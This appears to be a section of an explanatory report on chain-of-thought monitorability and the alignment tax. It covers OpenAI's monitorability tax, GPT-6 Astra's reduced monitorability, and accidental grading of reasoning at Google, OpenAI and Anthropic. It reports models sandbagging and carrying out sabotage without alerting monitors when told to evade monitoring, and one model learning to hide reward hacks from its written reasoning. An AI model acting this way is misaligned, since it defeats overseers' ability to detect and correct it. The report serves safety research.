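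A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor at the same level of capability.

To test this, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. They gave each model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. They measured capability as the average score on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), the 2025 AIME and programming problems from Codeforces. They could then compare how easy it was to monitor a small model that thought for a long time and a large model that thought briefly, when the two were about equally capable.

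The small model was generally easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to answer. OpenAI calls this cost a *monitorability tax*. It also uses the term for the capability that a developer gives up by spending the extra computation on the small model instead of letting the large one think for longer. An invented example shows how the two descriptions fit together:

| Model | Computation per token | Tokens written | Total computation | Capability | Monitorability |
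|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Large, longer reasoning | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Small, long reasoning | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 70% | 0.70 |

The small model costs twice as much to run as the large model with brief reasoning for the same capability, a tax of 100% by Leike's measure. It costs the same as the large model with longer reasoning but scores three points lower. OpenAI described the real loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

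Whether longer reasoning has a negative tax depends on what it is compared with. If a developer has only one model, letting it think for longer tends to make it more capable and easier to monitor. But if the developer can also choose the model's size, a larger model that thinks for less time will often be more capable for the same amount of computation. Choosing the more monitorable option then means giving up some capability, so the tax is positive.

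The result has several limitations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may be different on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also didn't count waiting time, and a small model that writes eight times as many tokens may take much longer to answer. On the other hand, the measured tax covers only the cost of answering, and a smaller model also costs less to pretrain.

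### Later models

OpenAI promised in April 2026 to report monitorability in the *system cards* of its future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's safety tests.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can choose what that reasoning reveals. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities therefore built over 14,000 tasks to measure whether models can shape their reasoning on request. Early results were reassuring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. In *GPT 5.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged from the next model's system card that its monitorability was mostly similar to that of earlier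 models.

GPT-6 Astra broke this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model so far and acknowledges that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. They found no sign of *steganography*, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI took this to mean that the risk may mostly involve tasks that need little reasoning.

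OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. If the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of this improvement could be because Astra's reasoning was less revealing. In a later update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

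Outside experts suspected that Astra's design was partly responsible for the drop in monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described part of the model as a looped transformer, like Huginn. This design reduces the computing power needed for each prompt but leaves some of the reasoning unwritten. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the drop to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right. If Korbak is right, the problem will be harder to avoid, because a company can change an architecture more easily than it can stop making its models more intelligent.

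*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that "our ability to rely on [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing." The commentary adds that Astra is much better at doing things without any chain of thought, which fits the earlier results with filler tokens.

Outsiders can study this question properly only in open models, because companies that sell closed models usually provide only a summary of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative relationship across 12 open models between accuracy and how much a model's reasoning helped weaker models. They also tested whether more helpful reasoning made errors easier to catch. Weak monitors judged whether solutions to MATH problems were correct, and the researchers scored the monitors from 0 to 1 on a measure that combined the share of wrong solutions they caught with the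 share of flagged solutions that were actually wrong.

The monitors scored 0.93 on reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.83 on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B when the researchers had planted the errors, but 0.80 and 0.47 when the models had made the errors themselves. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, yet its own mistakes were harder to catch than those of the smaller, less accurate GPT-OSS-20B, on which the monitors scored 0.63. On GPQA's science questions, the relationship between helpfulness and monitoring disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the weak monitors didn't know enough science. Clear reasoning therefore seems to help a weak checker in mathematics, where the steps contain most of what it needs, but it can't help with facts that the checker has no way to confirm.

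### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training on the reasoning text can make a model harder to monitor, even if the model becomes no more capable. Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning normally treats a chain of thought much like a model's internal activity, rewarding it only indirectly, through its contribution to the final answer. The chain can therefore contain things that the model has learned not to show in its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

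In October 2026, Google reported that this separation had failed in a small, non-production training run, when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

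Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently. If total hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, it would hack 126 times at the end, 46 of them silently. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, which may mean the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention.

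Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning no longer affected the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from one small run. Earlier work on training models against monitors that read their reasoning supports the same conclusion. The quoted figures don't show whether the penalty also increased hacking, because they compare only what the model wrote.

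The result also shows a weakness in process supervision as a safety method. Suppose a model writes that it will make a program return the expected test result without doing the calculation, and a grader penalizes that line. The model can then earn a better grade by solving the problem, or by cheating in the same way without writing the line. The grader can't distinguish between the two, and leaving out a line may well be easier to learn than solving the problem.

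A mathematical proof is different because the written steps are the work itself. If a model deletes a faulty step, it leaves a gap that a careful grader can mark down. Grading is therefore much safer for steps that the answer needs than for text that matters because it reveals the model's intentions, since the answer may be complete without that text.

This partly reconciles OpenAI's current practice with its 2023 claim that process supervision had a negative alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues graded each line of solutions that a model had written for a reader. A modern reasoning model works in a long private draft and then writes a separate answer, and OpenAI now tries not to grade the draft. Step grades also don't necessarily reward clarity. When Roytburg and colleagues scored their 12 models' reasoning with a process reward model, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning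 helped weaker models.

### Accidents and policies

OpenAI made the same mistake as Google. It reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some training runs had graded the reasoning of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

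The different outcomes at Google and OpenAI don't necessarily conflict. Google penalized a behavior that the model could stop mentioning, and applied the penalty throughout the run it studied. A grader that sees the reasoning but mainly judges something else will put less pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. No one yet knows how much grading a model can undergo before its reasoning becomes misleading.

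Anthropic had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller one. Redwood roughly estimated that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors reliably would have taken a couple of weeks. If that is right, the development tax of protecting the reasoning is tiny for a company of this size, although someone has to be responsible for the work.

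Even keeping the draft completely separate from grading may not remove the pressure on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly for reasons other than these accidents. A model trained to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of its draft too, because it may not distinguish sharply between the two. Greenblatt can't inspect how these models were trained, but if he is right, that would limit what a rule against grading the draft can achieve.

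The companies' policies on grading the reasoning differ:

- **OpenAI** aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning and hasn't changed this policy since the accidents. It also wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but as Gizmodo pointed out, it didn't define the limit.
- **Google** doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the accidental penalty as an example of why.
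- **Anthropic** disclosed the recent exposures as technical errors. Redwood thought that the company's priorities had been unclear when it trained the earlier Opus 4, and noted that its risk report for Mythos relied little on monitoring the reasoning.
- **DeepSeek** rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, which is a mild form of grading the text.

These policies also complicate research on improving monitorability. Anwar and colleagues increased monitorability with a reward that depends on the reasoning, so a developer who avoids every reward of this kind would give up that gain. OpenAI's wording does not rule out all such rewards, since Guan and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding "strong optimization pressure" on the chain of thought.

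### What adoption can show

People who believe the alignment tax is negative often cite adoption as evidence. They argue that companies in a competitive market would have dropped any safety method that hurt performance. Every major developer uses some form of training on preferences, and all of them now sell models that reason before answering.

Widespread adoption is reasonable evidence that the methods are worth their cost to the companies. A developer can see internal test results, customer complaints and sales figures that never appear in a paper, and it loses money if it chooses badly. Adoption also makes it unlikely that the published gains are lucky results on a few benchmarks. For RLHF, it supports the results of the preference studies.

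Companies adopt methods as whole packages. RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness, and a chain of thought combines extra computation with readable text. Adoption alone therefore doesn't show whether checkability improved performance, made no difference or slightly reduced it.

Many closed reasoning models show users only a summary of the reasoning, so customers pay for a long chain of thought they can't check. This suggests that most customers don't buy these models for readable reasoning. The companies can still read the full reasoning, and OpenAI uses it to find reward hacking during training. That may improve its models indirectly, but no company has published a comparison showing how much.

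Adoption doesn't show that a method has no alignment tax. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". It hasn't said how large the cost is. A company may accept such a cost because it cares about safety, fears an expensive accident or wants to satisfy governments and customers, whether or not the safer system performs better.

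Decisions not to adopt a method are just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek abandoned process reward models because of the extra computation they required and the risk of reward hacking, so performance was a large part of its decision. OpenAI and Google don't grade their models' reasoning, partly to keep it informative. They may be giving up a useful training signal, or one that would barely improve performance. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company has published a performance comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without such grades.

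Commercial choices are most informative when performance and checkability conflict, as they did with Astra. OpenAI released the model despite measuring a loss of monitorability. It added more monitoring and judged the model safe enough on other grounds, but it didn't wait until Astra's reasoning was as easy to monitor as Sol's. If Fortune's account of the architecture is correct, OpenAI also accepted some unwritten reasoning in exchange for lower computing costs. A company that expected checkability to earn back its cost would have had a commercial reason to choose differently.
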